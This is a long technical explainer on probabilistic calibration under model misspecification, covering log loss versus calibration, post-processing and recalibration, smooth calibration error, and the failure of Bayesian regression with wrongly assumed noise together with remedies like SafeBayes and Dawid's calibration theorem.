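At the minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the intercept and the slope are both zero. For log loss these conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}[y-f(x)]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[x\,(y-f(x))]=0.$$

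They hold whether or not the model is right. The first condition means that the average forecast equals the base rate, here 0.5. It depends on the model having an intercept. The logistic model in the barometer example had none, and its forecasts averaged 0.5 when the base rate was 0.7.

The second condition means the errors are uncorrelated with the input. In the example, overconfidence in the overlap has to balance underconfidence outside it when each error is multiplied by its input's distance from zero. Inputs in the overlap are closer to zero, so the errors there have to be larger.

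Neither condition amounts to calibration, although people have long assumed that training on log loss is enough. An older edition of *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the popular Python library scikit-learn, described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it directly optimises log loss. Błasiok and colleagues quote this as a common belief and use the example to refute it. The current edition describes logistic regression only as more likely to be calibrated, because the S-curve matches the loss, which gives the base-rate condition. It also notes that the data in its demonstration follow a logistic model.

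### Why log loss rejects a calibrated model

The only calibrated model in the class has a slope of zero. It forecasts 0.5 for every input, and it is calibrated because the outcome is 1 half the time. With any other slope, each input gets a different forecast, so the model is calibrated only if it matches $p^*$ exactly, which no logistic curve does.

The miscalibrated curve nevertheless has a lower log loss than the constant forecast, 0.424 nats against 0.693. Raising the slope slightly from zero moves forecasts outside the overlap from 0.5 towards the true probability of 0 or 1, which lowers the loss in proportion to the slope. It also moves forecasts inside the overlap away from the true probability of 0.5, but the loss is almost flat near the best forecast, so it rises there only in proportion to the square of the slope. For a small enough slope, the decrease is larger than the increase,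 so the overall loss falls.

Log loss adds calibration error and grouping loss. The constant has no calibration error but 0.347 nats of grouping loss. The logistic curve has no grouping loss, because it never gives two different inputs the same forecast, and 0.078 nats of calibration error. Wessel and colleagues note, for weather models, that a proper loss may favour more informative forecasts even if they are miscalibrated. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of better calibration.

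### Different losses, different models

Any strictly proper loss would lead to the truth if the class were well-specified. When the class is misspecified, as Gopalan and Hu explain, training finds the member closest to the truth, but the measure of distance depends on the loss. It is the KL divergence for log loss and the average squared difference between the forecast and the true chance for squared error.

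Training the same logistic curve on squared error gives a slope of about 1.14 instead of 1.447. The condition at the minimum is now

$$\mathbb{E}[x\,f(x)(1-f(x))\,(y-f(x))]=0.$$

The extra factor $f(1-f)$ is largest for forecasts near 0.5 and close to zero for forecasts near 0 or 1. Squared error therefore gives more weight to the overlap, where it reduces the average overconfidence from 0.17 to 0.14, but underconfidence outside the overlap rises from 0.07 to 0.11. With this loss, the average forecast doesn't have to equal the base rate, although here it does because of the symmetry.

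| Predictor | Forecast at 0.9 | Forecast at 1.1 | Log loss (nats) | Squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Logistic curve, trained on log loss | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.424 | 0.147 | 0.118 |
| Logistic curve, trained on squared error | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.431 | 0.145 | 0.121 |
| Best decision tree with one split | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.477 | 0.167 | 0 |

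Each logistic curve scores better than the other under the loss used to fit it, and neither is closer to the truth in any absolute sense. The choice between them depends on which errors matter. Proper losses all rank the perfect forecast best but can rank imperfect ones differently, so *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) treats the loss as a design decision.

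Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, show how large the effect can be. They fitted models based on sequences of three letters to a list of English words, 12% of which they had replaced with French and German ones. Such simple models can't fit both the common English words and the rare foreign ones. Log loss penalises very small probabilities heavily, so the model trained on it spread its probability thinly and produced strings like "brappost". A second model had a worse log loss (12.26 against 11.25) but fitted common words better, and its samples included "to", "the", "not" and "of". It scored slightly better on the logarithm of the log loss (2.18 against 2.22), because the second logarithm reduces the penalty for rare words. However, this loss is proper only if all the candidate models are calibrated. Without that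 restriction, it can give a wrong model a better score than the true distribution, even when the true distribution is one of the candidates.

Choosing a loss to suit the purpose doesn't always help. In simulations of time-series forecasts, *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) found a benefit only when the model was flexible enough to respond to what the loss rewarded. Among such models, the benefit grew with misspecification. A logistic curve with one input has little flexibility, so changing its loss shifts error between the overlap and the region outside it but barely changes the ECE.

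### A test that doesn't mention the truth

What the logistic curve lacks is a way to change its forecasts without changing anything else. Let $\kappa$ be any function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$, and replace each forecast $f(x)$ with $\kappa(f(x))$. This is post-processing, and it uses only the model's output, not the input. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss $\ell$, a predictor $f$ is calibrated exactly when

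$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,f(x))]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))]\quad\text{for every } \kappa.$$

Suppose first that $f$ is calibrated, and consider all cases with forecast $v$. The outcome is 1 in a fraction $v$ of them. Because the loss is proper, no single forecast for these cases has a lower average loss than $v$, so changing $v$ to $\kappa(v)$ can't reduce their average loss. This holds for every $v$, so applying $\kappa$ can't reduce the overall average loss either.

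Now suppose that $f$ is not calibrated, and let $\kappa(v)$ be the actual frequency of outcome 1 among cases with forecast $v$. Replacing each forecast $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ never raises the loss, because $\kappa(v)$ is the best single forecast for those cases. The loss is strictly proper, so it falls wherever $\kappa(v)$ differs from $v$. Such cases make up a positive share of the total, so the overall loss falls and $f$ fails the condition.

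The idea goes back to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998. It requires only that no function of the predictor's output has a lower loss than the output itself. This is much weaker than requiring the lowest loss of all predictors, which is almost never achieved, and a predictor can satisfy it while being far from the truth.

In the example, the best $\kappa$ turns forecasts below 0.19 into 0, forecasts between 0.19 and 0.81 into 0.5, and higher ones into 1. This lowers the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347. Training couldn't produce this improvement because the adjusted forecasts no longer follow a logistic curve.

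Unlike the logistic curve, the decision tree with the lowest loss on unlimited data must be calibrated, even if it has too few splits. This is because a tree divides the inputs into regions by a series of yes-or-no splits and gives each region one forecast. Changing those forecasts gives another tree with the same splits, so the model class already contains every post-processed version of each tree. The best tree with a single split divides the inputs at $x=1$ (or, equally well, at $x=-1$) and predicts 1/3 below that point and 1 above it. It is perfectly calibrated, although its forecast is wrong for three quarters of all inputs and its log loss is higher than the logistic curve's.

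### Recalibration

Recalibration applies the same argument by choosing a family of functions $\kappa$ and finding the one with the lowest proper loss on held-out examples. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so a $\kappa$ fitted to the training examples would push forecasts too close to 0 and 1, according to scikit-learn.

Platt scaling, which corrected the oversized weights in the previous section, fits $\sigma(As+B)$ to held-out examples, where $s$ is the model's log-odds. Here it returns $A=1$ and $B=0$ and leaves the ECE at 0.118, however many held-out examples it uses. The log-odds are $1.447x$, so every rescaled model is still a logistic curve in $x$, and training has already found the best of those.

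$A$ is also the calibration slope that medical researchers use. Here it equals its ideal value of 1, even though the model's forecasts of 0.80 come true half the time. A slope of 1 rules out forecasts that are too extreme or too moderate overall, but not errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

Isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing $\kappa$ with the lowest squared error, which is a step function. In the example, the actual frequency rises with the forecast, so unlimited held-out data would give the three steps 0, 0.5 and 1. According to the scikit-learn documentation, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples but is prone to overfitting with fewer.

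Some overfitting remains at the edges of the steps even with a lot of data. The first few held-out examples just below $x=1$ may all happen to be 1s. On average, there is one such example between $x=1$ and the first 0 below it. Isotonic regression groups these examples with those above the step and gives them a forecast of 1. A later case in that narrow strip has outcome 0 half the time, which makes its log loss infinite. The strip shrinks as the data grow, but anyone who recalibrates this way and reports log loss should keep the forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

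With enough data, isotonic regression recovers the true chances, which is more than calibration requires. It can do so because no two inputs share a forecast. If several inputs did, the best $\kappa$ would return only the average of their true chances.

A small change to the example produces an error that recalibration can't reduce. Let $x$ be spread evenly from −3 to 3, and let the outcome be 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1 and 0 otherwise. The true chances are 0 or 1 everywhere, so a perfect forecast is possible. But the data are symmetric about zero, so the best logistic curve is flat and predicts the base rate, 1/3, for every input. All of its excess log loss, 0.64 nats, is grouping loss. The same model class, trained on the same loss with unlimited data, is perfectly calibrated in this misspecified problem but badly miscalibrated in the earlier one.

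Averages can also hide errors in identifiable groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated over all patients but not over the few with a particular medical history. If $\kappa$ may depend on the group as well as on the forecast, the same proof shows that a model that cannot be improved in this way is calibrated within each group, a stronger property called multicalibration. It requires a list of groups and enough held-out cases from each, and it still ensures only that forecasts are right on average within each group.

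### How much improvement means how much miscalibration

The exact theorem allows any function $\kappa$, including ones that change sharply between nearby forecasts. A neural network can't represent all of these, and nobody could estimate them from data. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a second version that allows only functions that change gradually.

It measures miscalibration with the smooth calibration error,

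$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

where $\eta$ takes values between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than its argument does (it is "1-Lipschitz"). If $\eta$ could jump freely, the maximum would be the ECE. The possible improvement is the post-processing gap,

$$\mathrm{pGap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]-\min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2\big],$$

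where the adjustment $\kappa(v)-v$ has to be equally gradual. The theorem for squared error is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\le\mathrm{pGap}(f)\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

Both halves come from expanding a square. Adding $\eta(f)$ to the forecast lowers the expected squared error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta(f)]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2].$$

The first term is at most $2\,\mathrm{smCE}$ and the second only reduces the gain, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, we take the $\eta$ that attains the smooth calibration error and add $\mathrm{smCE}\cdot\eta$ to the forecast. The gain is then at least $2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2-\mathrm{smCE}^2=\mathrm{smCE}^2$. If an adjusted forecast falls outside $[0,1]$, moving it back to the nearest end reduces the error further.

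For the logistic curve trained on log loss, smCE is about 0.012, and pGap is about 0.013, which is between the theorem's limits of 0.00015 and 0.025. Replacing the forecasts with the true chances would lower the squared error by 0.022. Gradual adjustments capture only a little over half of that gain because they can't jump from 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0.81.

The model's smCE is only 0.012, about a tenth of its ECE, although Błasiok and colleagues call the model severely miscalibrated. The smCE is smaller because it lets the frequencies of 0.5 just below a forecast of 0.81 and 1 just above it partly offset each other. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain smCE as the average distance, up to a factor of two, that forecasts would have to move to become calibrated if the inputs behind them were arranged as favourably as possible.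 This makes smCE stable under small changes in the forecasts, unlike the ECE. The forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 from the first section, for two inputs with certain outcomes, have an ECE of 0.499 but an smCE of about 0.0005.

The stability has a drawback for people who act on the forecasts. Suppose the two forecasts were swapped, with 0.501 for the event that never happens and 0.499 for the one that always does. The smCE is still about 0.0005, but someone who bets on every event with a forecast above 0.5 and against every other loses every bet. The opposite bets would all win. Gopalan and colleagues prove that forecasts with a tiny smCE can fail this completely. The known remedy is to add a little random noise to the forecasts before using them, which in this example gives each bet about an even chance of winning.

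For log loss, the gap needs a different definition. If the true chances are 0.1 and 0.9 and the forecasts are almost 0 and almost 1, smCE is only about 0.05, but the possible improvement in log loss grows without limit as the forecasts approach 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the gradual adjustments to the log-odds instead of the probabilities. They redefine smCE to match and obtain a similar pair of bounds. The redefined smCE is never smaller than the ordinary one.

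### What this implies for large networks

Gradual adjustments are simple functions, so a few extra layers of a neural network can compute them. Adding those layers to a noticeably miscalibrated network could therefore lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many modern networks are calibrated without being close to the truth, since such an easy improvement would already have been made during training or by the engineers.

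They prove one formal version of this. Suppose the model class contains $\kappa\circ f$ (the model $f$ followed by the adjustment $\kappa$) whenever it contains $f$, and training minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity. If an adjustment raises the complexity by at most 1, then $\mathrm{pGap}\le\lambda$ and $\mathrm{smCE}\le\sqrt\lambda$, since otherwise the adjusted model would have had a lower total. If complexity is the number of layers and one layer is enough for the adjustment, $\lambda$ is the reduction in squared error needed to justify another layer. With $\lambda=0.0001$, smCE is at most 0.01.

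Real training doesn't search for the best network of each depth, as this recipe does, and the claim that it behaves as if it penalised complexity is a conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues say they have no proof that ordinary training of a deep network gives a calibrated model. The theorem is more reliable for diagnosing miscalibration than for predicting whether training will produce a calibrated network. If a network is miscalibrated, some simple function of its output would lower its loss on new data, regardless of why training didn't find it.

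The words "on new data" matter because all these results assume unlimited data, with every expectation taken over the true distribution rather than a training set. Błasiok and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for language models that see each training text about once, since their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text. The assumption is poor for a network that trains repeatedly on a small dataset until it fits every example. Such a network may have no room for improvement on its training set but plenty on new cases, and Błasiok and colleagues offer this as the reason an earlier generation of image classifiers was miscalibrated.

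In *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) remove the assumption for some simpler models. They train on $n$ examples with an ordinary penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the fitted function. If training finds the minimum, smCE on the training examples is at most $\sqrt\lambda$, and smCE on new cases can exceed this bound only by terms that shrink as $n$ grows. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers the bound on the training examples but lets the model overfit, so the best $\lambda$ balances these two effects. In one of their experiments, a very strong penalty also brought smCE close to zero, by flattening all the forecasts to the base rate.

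Their bounds are loose. For a flexible curve fitted to one input, the bound that depends only on the penalty requires about nine million examples to guarantee an smCE below 0.2. The requirement that the class contain its own adjusted versions is also hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami prove that one standard class of smooth functions meets it with one input but not with two or more, for which they give a weaker bound. Recalibration always has one input, the model's own output, so the stronger bound applies to it even when the original model is a large network.

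The main theorem also covers only two outcomes, though *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to many, as language models require. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy either. Years of making a calibrated network larger may lower its loss without changing its calibration.

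## Bayesian regression with the wrong noise assumption

The logistic regressions in the last two sections each ended up with a single set of weights. A Bayesian analysis keeps many. It starts with a prior, which gives every member $\theta$ of the model class a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability (or density) that $\theta$ gave to the observed outcomes. After rescaling, the product is the posterior, and predictions are averages over it:

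$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\int f_\theta(y\mid x)\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta.$$

Averaging over the parameters should guard against overconfidence, because the forecast then includes the uncertainty about them. If rain follows all five falls of the barometer, the free table from the first section gives rain a probability of 1. A Bayesian who starts by considering all chances of rain equally likely forecasts 6/7, or 0.86, because a true chance of 0.8 could easily have produced five wet days too.

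However, the average includes only members of the model class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a coin and two models, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with 0.8. If the coin is fair, both models are equally wrong. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in 37% of such samples. The averaged forecast for the next toss is then almost exactly 0.8 or 0.2, nearly the same as the forecast from the favoured model alone.

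### An experiment with easy points

Linear regression models a number $y$ as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise. The standard version assumes that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every input. In the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested Bayesian prediction when only that assumption is false.

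In their simplest design, a fair coin decides whether each example is noisy or easy. In a noisy example, $x$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $y$ is noise centered on zero. An easy example is exactly $(0,0)$. The models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50. The correct curve is the flat line $y=0$, which belongs to the simplest model and passes through the easy points.

The main experiment replaced the polynomials with 50 separate inputs, each standard normal. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 0.05. In about half the examples, however, all the inputs and the outcome were zero. Model $p$ used the first $p$ inputs, with $p$ from 0 to 50, and the priors were standard. The prior on $p$ favoured small models, but a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

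The best-in-class model uses the four relevant inputs with their true weights and a noise variance of 0.025, the average of 0.05 at the noisy points and 0 at the easy ones. It predicts the correct mean outcome for every input, and its mean squared error is exactly 0.025, as its noise variance implies. But it isn't calibrated at each input. Its 95% prediction intervals contain the outcome 83% of the time at the noisy points and always at the easy ones.

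For the control runs, Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points and gave every example a noise variance of 0.025, which made the model correct. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

### Risk curves and recovery

With the correct model, Bayesian prediction did very well. It found the right number of inputs and estimated its own error accurately, and its results were practically the same with 100 available inputs as with 50.

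With the easy points, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs as the data grew. Up to about 100 examples, the squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in the class. The predictions were also overconfident, with a larger squared error than the predictive distribution implied. They eventually recovered, but this took far more examples with 100 available inputs than with 50.

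This pattern suggests that the posterior would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore call the problem inconsistency, but they have only experimental evidence for it in regression. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

In the polynomial version, the curve fitted to 100 examples wiggled far from zero. Fitting the same models to only the noisy points gave good predictions, even though this discarded the easy points, which made up half the data and lay exactly on the right curve. When the easy points had a little spread, the same failures appeared on a smaller scale.

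The failure also occurs without a choice among models of different sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with a single model that always used all 50 inputs, which is Bayesian ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). It again predicted badly and overconfidently at first, and it recovered very slowly. The *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* describes the average weights with fewer than 300 examples as ridiculous. Estimating the strength of the penalty from the data by the usual Bayesian method didn't help, although that method performed best when the model was correct.

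### Why the complex models win

The easy points reward a close fit without making complexity more expensive. With the priors in the experiment, the logarithm of the factor by which the data favour the $p$-input model over the model with no inputs is

$$\left(1+\frac n2\right)\log\frac{s_0}{s_p}-\tfrac12\log\det\left(I+X^\top X\right),$$

where $X$ is the table of inputs and $s_p$ is the variation left over after fitting $p$ inputs. (This ignores the intercept, which hardly matters here.) The first term is the benefit of a closer fit. The second is the price of spreading the prior over $p$ weights. An easy point adds a row of zeros to $X$ and leaves no variation to explain, so it changes neither $s_p$ nor the price. It only increases $n$. If half the points are easy, the benefit roughly doubles and the price stays the same.

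Suppose there are 25 noisy points and 50 inputs, none of which has any real effect. The penalty for using all 50 inputs is about 45 nats. Without easy points, the benefit is about 35 nats, so the simplest model correctly wins. Adding 25 easy points raises the benefit to about 67 nats. The prior favours the simplest model over the largest by about 850 to 1, but that is worth only 7 nats, so the largest model wins easily.

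The same calculation explains the recovery. With 100 noisy and 100 easy points, the benefit is again about 67 nats, but the penalty has risen to 108 because the data now tightly constrain all 50 weights. With 100 useless inputs instead of 50, the benefit is about 228 nats and the penalty is 190, so the largest model still beats the simplest one at 200 examples.

### Better log loss, worse predictions

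Here the Bayesian average has a lower log loss on new data than the best single model, even though overfitting would normally make its predictions worse. This happens because uncertainty about the weights substitutes for the uneven noise. The model multiplies each weight by an input, so errors in the weights have no effect on the prediction when all inputs are zero and a large effect elsewhere. The average over many models therefore has a small variance at the easy points and a large one at the noisy points, as the true distribution does and no single model in the class does.

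The table gives approximate values for the example with 25 noisy points, 25 easy points and 50 useless inputs:

| | Best-in-class model | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance at easy points | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Predicted variance at noisy points | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Actual squared error at noisy points | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Predicted squared error, all points | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Actual squared error, all points | 0.025 | 0.048 |
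| Log loss (nats) | −0.43 | −0.90 |

Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes, because a density can exceed 1. The Bayesian average gains enough at the easy points to make up for its bad predictions at the noisy ones. Its squared error is nearly twice that of the best-in-class model and about 1.7 times its own predicted value. The best-in-class model's predicted error matches its actual error only on average. At the noisy points, its actual error is twice the predicted one.

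Any single member of the class with near-minimal log loss also has near-minimal squared error. This does not hold for mixtures, because a mixture of normal distributions is generally not normal and so lies outside the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of members is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single member. This could not happen if the class contained all its mixtures.

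A theorem by Barron bounds the log loss of Bayesian prediction even under misspecification. If one predicts each outcome from the earlier ones, the expected total log loss exceeds that of the best-in-class model by at most a small term, here about $3\log n$, or 14 nats at 100 examples. The posterior can meet this bound without settling near the best-in-class model, by mixing bad models that predict well together.

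In one run of the main experiment, the Bayesian average was more than 30 nats ahead of the best-in-class model after about 90 examples. Such a lead is practically impossible if the model and prior are right. When $\theta$ is the true model, the ratio of the average's density to $\theta$'s density has expected value at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of a lead of $K$ nats or more is at most $e^{-K}$. For 30 nats, that is about 1 in 10 trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss also measures how far a code can compress the data. Someone who only wants low log loss, for example to compress files, has no reason to avoid it.

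### Where posteriors settle, and how wide they are

Statisticians have studied posteriors under misspecification since at least Berk's work in 1966. The standard result is that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the best model in the class as data accumulate. These conditions are stronger than those needed when the model is correct. One of the weakest known versions, by De Blasi and Walker, requires that finitely many neighbourhoods of any given size, however small, can cover the whole class. The class in the experiment meets this condition with 50 or 100 inputs, which is why the posterior eventually recovers. With infinitely many inputs, the class doesn't meet it and the theorem no longer applies. Infinitely many inputs don't cause this problem when the model is correct.

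Even a posterior that settles in the right place can have the wrong width. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe a result by Kleijn and van der Vaart from 2012. In large samples the posterior is approximately normal, with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, but the estimate at its centre varies between samples with covariance

$$\frac{V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}}{n}.$$

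$V$ is the average curvature of the log loss at the best-in-class model, and $\Lambda$ is the average squared slope (in matrix form) there. The two are equal if the model is correct, but usually not otherwise. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, but when $V$ and $\Lambda$ differ, it can contain the best-in-class value far less than 95% of the time.

In a regression with one input where half the points are easy, the noisy points have a noise variance of 0.05, but the model averages in the easy points and estimates 0.025. Only the noisy half carries information about the slope, so the slope's posterior variance is $0.025/(n/2)=0.05/n$. The slope estimate's actual variance across samples is $0.05/(n/2)=0.1/n$. The posterior standard deviation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the 95% intervals contain the true slope only 83% of the time, however much data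 there is. If only a tenth of the points were noisy, the intervals would contain it 46% of the time. Other noise patterns can make the intervals too wide.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight relative to the prior. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, known as the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid\text{data})\propto\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n f_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)^{\eta}.$$

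With $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. In ridge regression, lowering $\eta$ has the same effect on the average weights as strengthening the ridge penalty. In the example with 25 noisy and 25 easy points, $\eta=0.4$ reduces the benefit of the 50 useless inputs from 67 to about 20 nats, but reduces the penalty for including them only from 45 to 35. The simplest model therefore scores best again.

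There is also a more general argument, which turns the wrong model into a correct one. Let $f^*$ be the true joint density of input and outcome, let $\theta^\circ$ be the best-in-class model, and define new densities

$$f^*(x,y)\left(\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta^\circ}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, none of these densities integrates to more than 1, and together they form a legitimate model class. At $\theta=\theta^\circ$ the ratio is 1 and the density equals the true density $f^*$, so the new class is well-specified. Applying Bayes' rule to it gives the posterior with power $\eta$. The terms $f^*$ and $f_{\theta^\circ}$ cancel because they don't depend on $\theta$, so the method can be used without knowing them. The theorems for well-specified models then apply, and the posterior concentrates on $\theta^\circ$, though more slowly than with a larger power.

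### Choosing the power

The right power depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each power, it goes through the data in order, predicts each outcome from the earlier ones, and adds up the losses. It then chooses the power with the lowest total loss.

Scoring the averaged prediction by log loss would favour powers near 1, because hypercompression is strongest there. One version of SafeBayes therefore uses the expected log loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior. Another uses the log loss of the model with the posterior's average parameters. A mixture that lies outside the class cannot improve either score.

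With easy points, both versions of SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples as in the control runs to reach the same squared error, as expected, because half the examples carried little information. The random-draw version typically chose a power near 0.4. When the model was correct, both versions were only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at averaging over models, and they were better in ridge regression because the prior had allowed for much larger weights than the true ones. The average-parameter version usually had the lower squared error but was underconfident, while the random-draw version estimated its own error more accurately.

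More familiar remedies did worse. AIC and BIC, two common criteria for choosing a model, had severe problems with these data, as did cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the data). Using cross-validation to choose the power failed with log loss. With squared error it gave good predictions, but it can't assess how large the remaining error is.

The power SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the examples, even if that order is arbitrary. The proof that it finds a suitable power requires a limit on how far the densities of any two models can differ, and regression with normal noise has no such limit.

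Wu and Martin compared it with three other ways of choosing the power. Holmes and Walker match the information gained from the data to what a correct model would give. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin resample the data and adjust the power until credible intervals contain the estimate from the original data as often as they should. In simulations of linear and yes-or-no regression, Syring and Martin's method kept coverage closest to the stated level overall, unsurprisingly, since it is the only one that targets coverage directly. Some models were so badly wrong that none of the four methods could correct for it.

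In the one-input example, a power of 0.5 doubles the posterior variance of the slope and gives exactly the right coverage. With several parameters, $V$ and $\Lambda$ can differ by a different factor in each direction, in which case no single power corrects every direction.

### Does it happen with real data?

In 2014 Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that an analyst would presumably notice the easy points in practice, and that whether similar failures occur in real data needed further study. Their only evidence came from Jansen, who had tried a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes on several real datasets. Ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them, but this was not a clear test because the hybrid also did poorly in the easy-point experiment.

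In a preliminary study available by 2017, De Heide fitted wave-shaped curves to daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and to air pollution measurements from London. The noise in both datasets appeared to be uneven. Ordinary Bayes overfitted, and SafeBayes predicted substantially better. The failure can therefore occur with real data too, but two datasets give little idea of how common it is.

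### Calibrating the predictions

*Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (Wu and Martin, 2021) explains why raising the likelihood to a power can't by itself make predictions calibrated. With plenty of data, the posterior concentrates on the best model in the class for any suitable power, so the predictions approach that model's. If the class is misspecified, that model's predictions are generally miscalibrated, and changing the power doesn't affect them.

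Wu and Martin instead leave the posterior alone and apply the power to the density used for prediction:

$$f^{(\eta)}(y)\propto\int f_\theta(y)^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta.$$

Raising a normal density to the power $\eta$ divides its variance by $\eta$, however much data there is. The value of $\eta$ is chosen by resampling the data, so that new outcomes fall below a chosen quantile of the prediction about as often as they should.

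This is a form of recalibration, and it has the same limit. In the experiment with easy points, the best-in-class model's 95% intervals contain about 92% of all outcomes. A power of 0.71 widens them enough to contain 95%, but the widened intervals contain 90% of outcomes at noisy points and 100% at easy ones. Getting the coverage right at both kinds of point would take a model whose noise can depend on the input.

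## A Bayesian weather forecaster who expects to be calibrated

The Bayesian regressions in the previous section were overconfident because their model of the noise was wrong. A Bayesian who believes in such a model doesn't expect to be overconfident. The statistician Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that any forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule is certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, whatever their model.

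Dawid's forecaster starts with a probability distribution $\Pi$ over all possible sequences of wet and dry days. Each day the forecaster uses $\Pi$ and everything known so far to work out the chance of rain tomorrow. Let $q_i$ be the forecast for day $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't.

A critic then picks a test set of days. The critic may use the forecast for a day and anything known before it, but not that day's weather, since otherwise the critic could pick only dry days. Let $s_i$ be 1 if day $i$ is in the test set and 0 if not, and let $n_k$ be the number of test days up to day $k$. If the test set never ends, then with probability one under $\Pi$,

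$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(Y_i-q_i)\to 0.$$

The frequency of rain on the test days therefore approaches the average forecast for those days. If the critic picks the days with forecasts close to 0.3, this is ordinary calibration. The theorem also applies to other selections, such as only Mondays or only days that follow two wet ones.

### Why the forecaster is certain

The forecast $q_i$ is the expected value of $Y_i$ under $\Pi$, given the past, so the expected error is zero every day, whatever happened before. The running total of the errors behaves like a gambler's winnings from fair bets, and choosing which days to bet on gives no advantage. This holds even if the weather on one day depends on the weather on another.

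The errors are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. After $n$ test days, the average error has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or about 0.016 for 1,000 days. To prove convergence, Dawid divides the first test day's error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. The variances of these terms add up to at most $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots)\approx 0.41$, so with probability one the sum of the terms converges to a finite value. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

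Every probability in this argument comes from $\Pi$, the distribution that the forecaster believes the weather follows. Well-specification is therefore something the forecaster believes. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, calls such forecasts "self-assured" to be calibrated and reserves "truly guaranteed" for calibration with probability one under the true distribution. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's article, gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This forecaster obeys all the rules of probability and is certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

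### When the belief is right

Suppose the weather really follows some distribution $P^*$ over sequences. The forecaster's confidence is justified if $P^*$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\Pi$, meaning that every set of sequences with positive probability under $P^*$ also has positive probability under $\Pi$. The sequences on which the forecaster fails a given test have probability zero under $\Pi$, so they then have probability zero under $P^*$ too.

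In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the same condition gives more than calibration. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that, under their theorem, the forecaster's probabilities for the entire future merge with the true ones, meaning that the largest difference between the two across all future events goes to zero.

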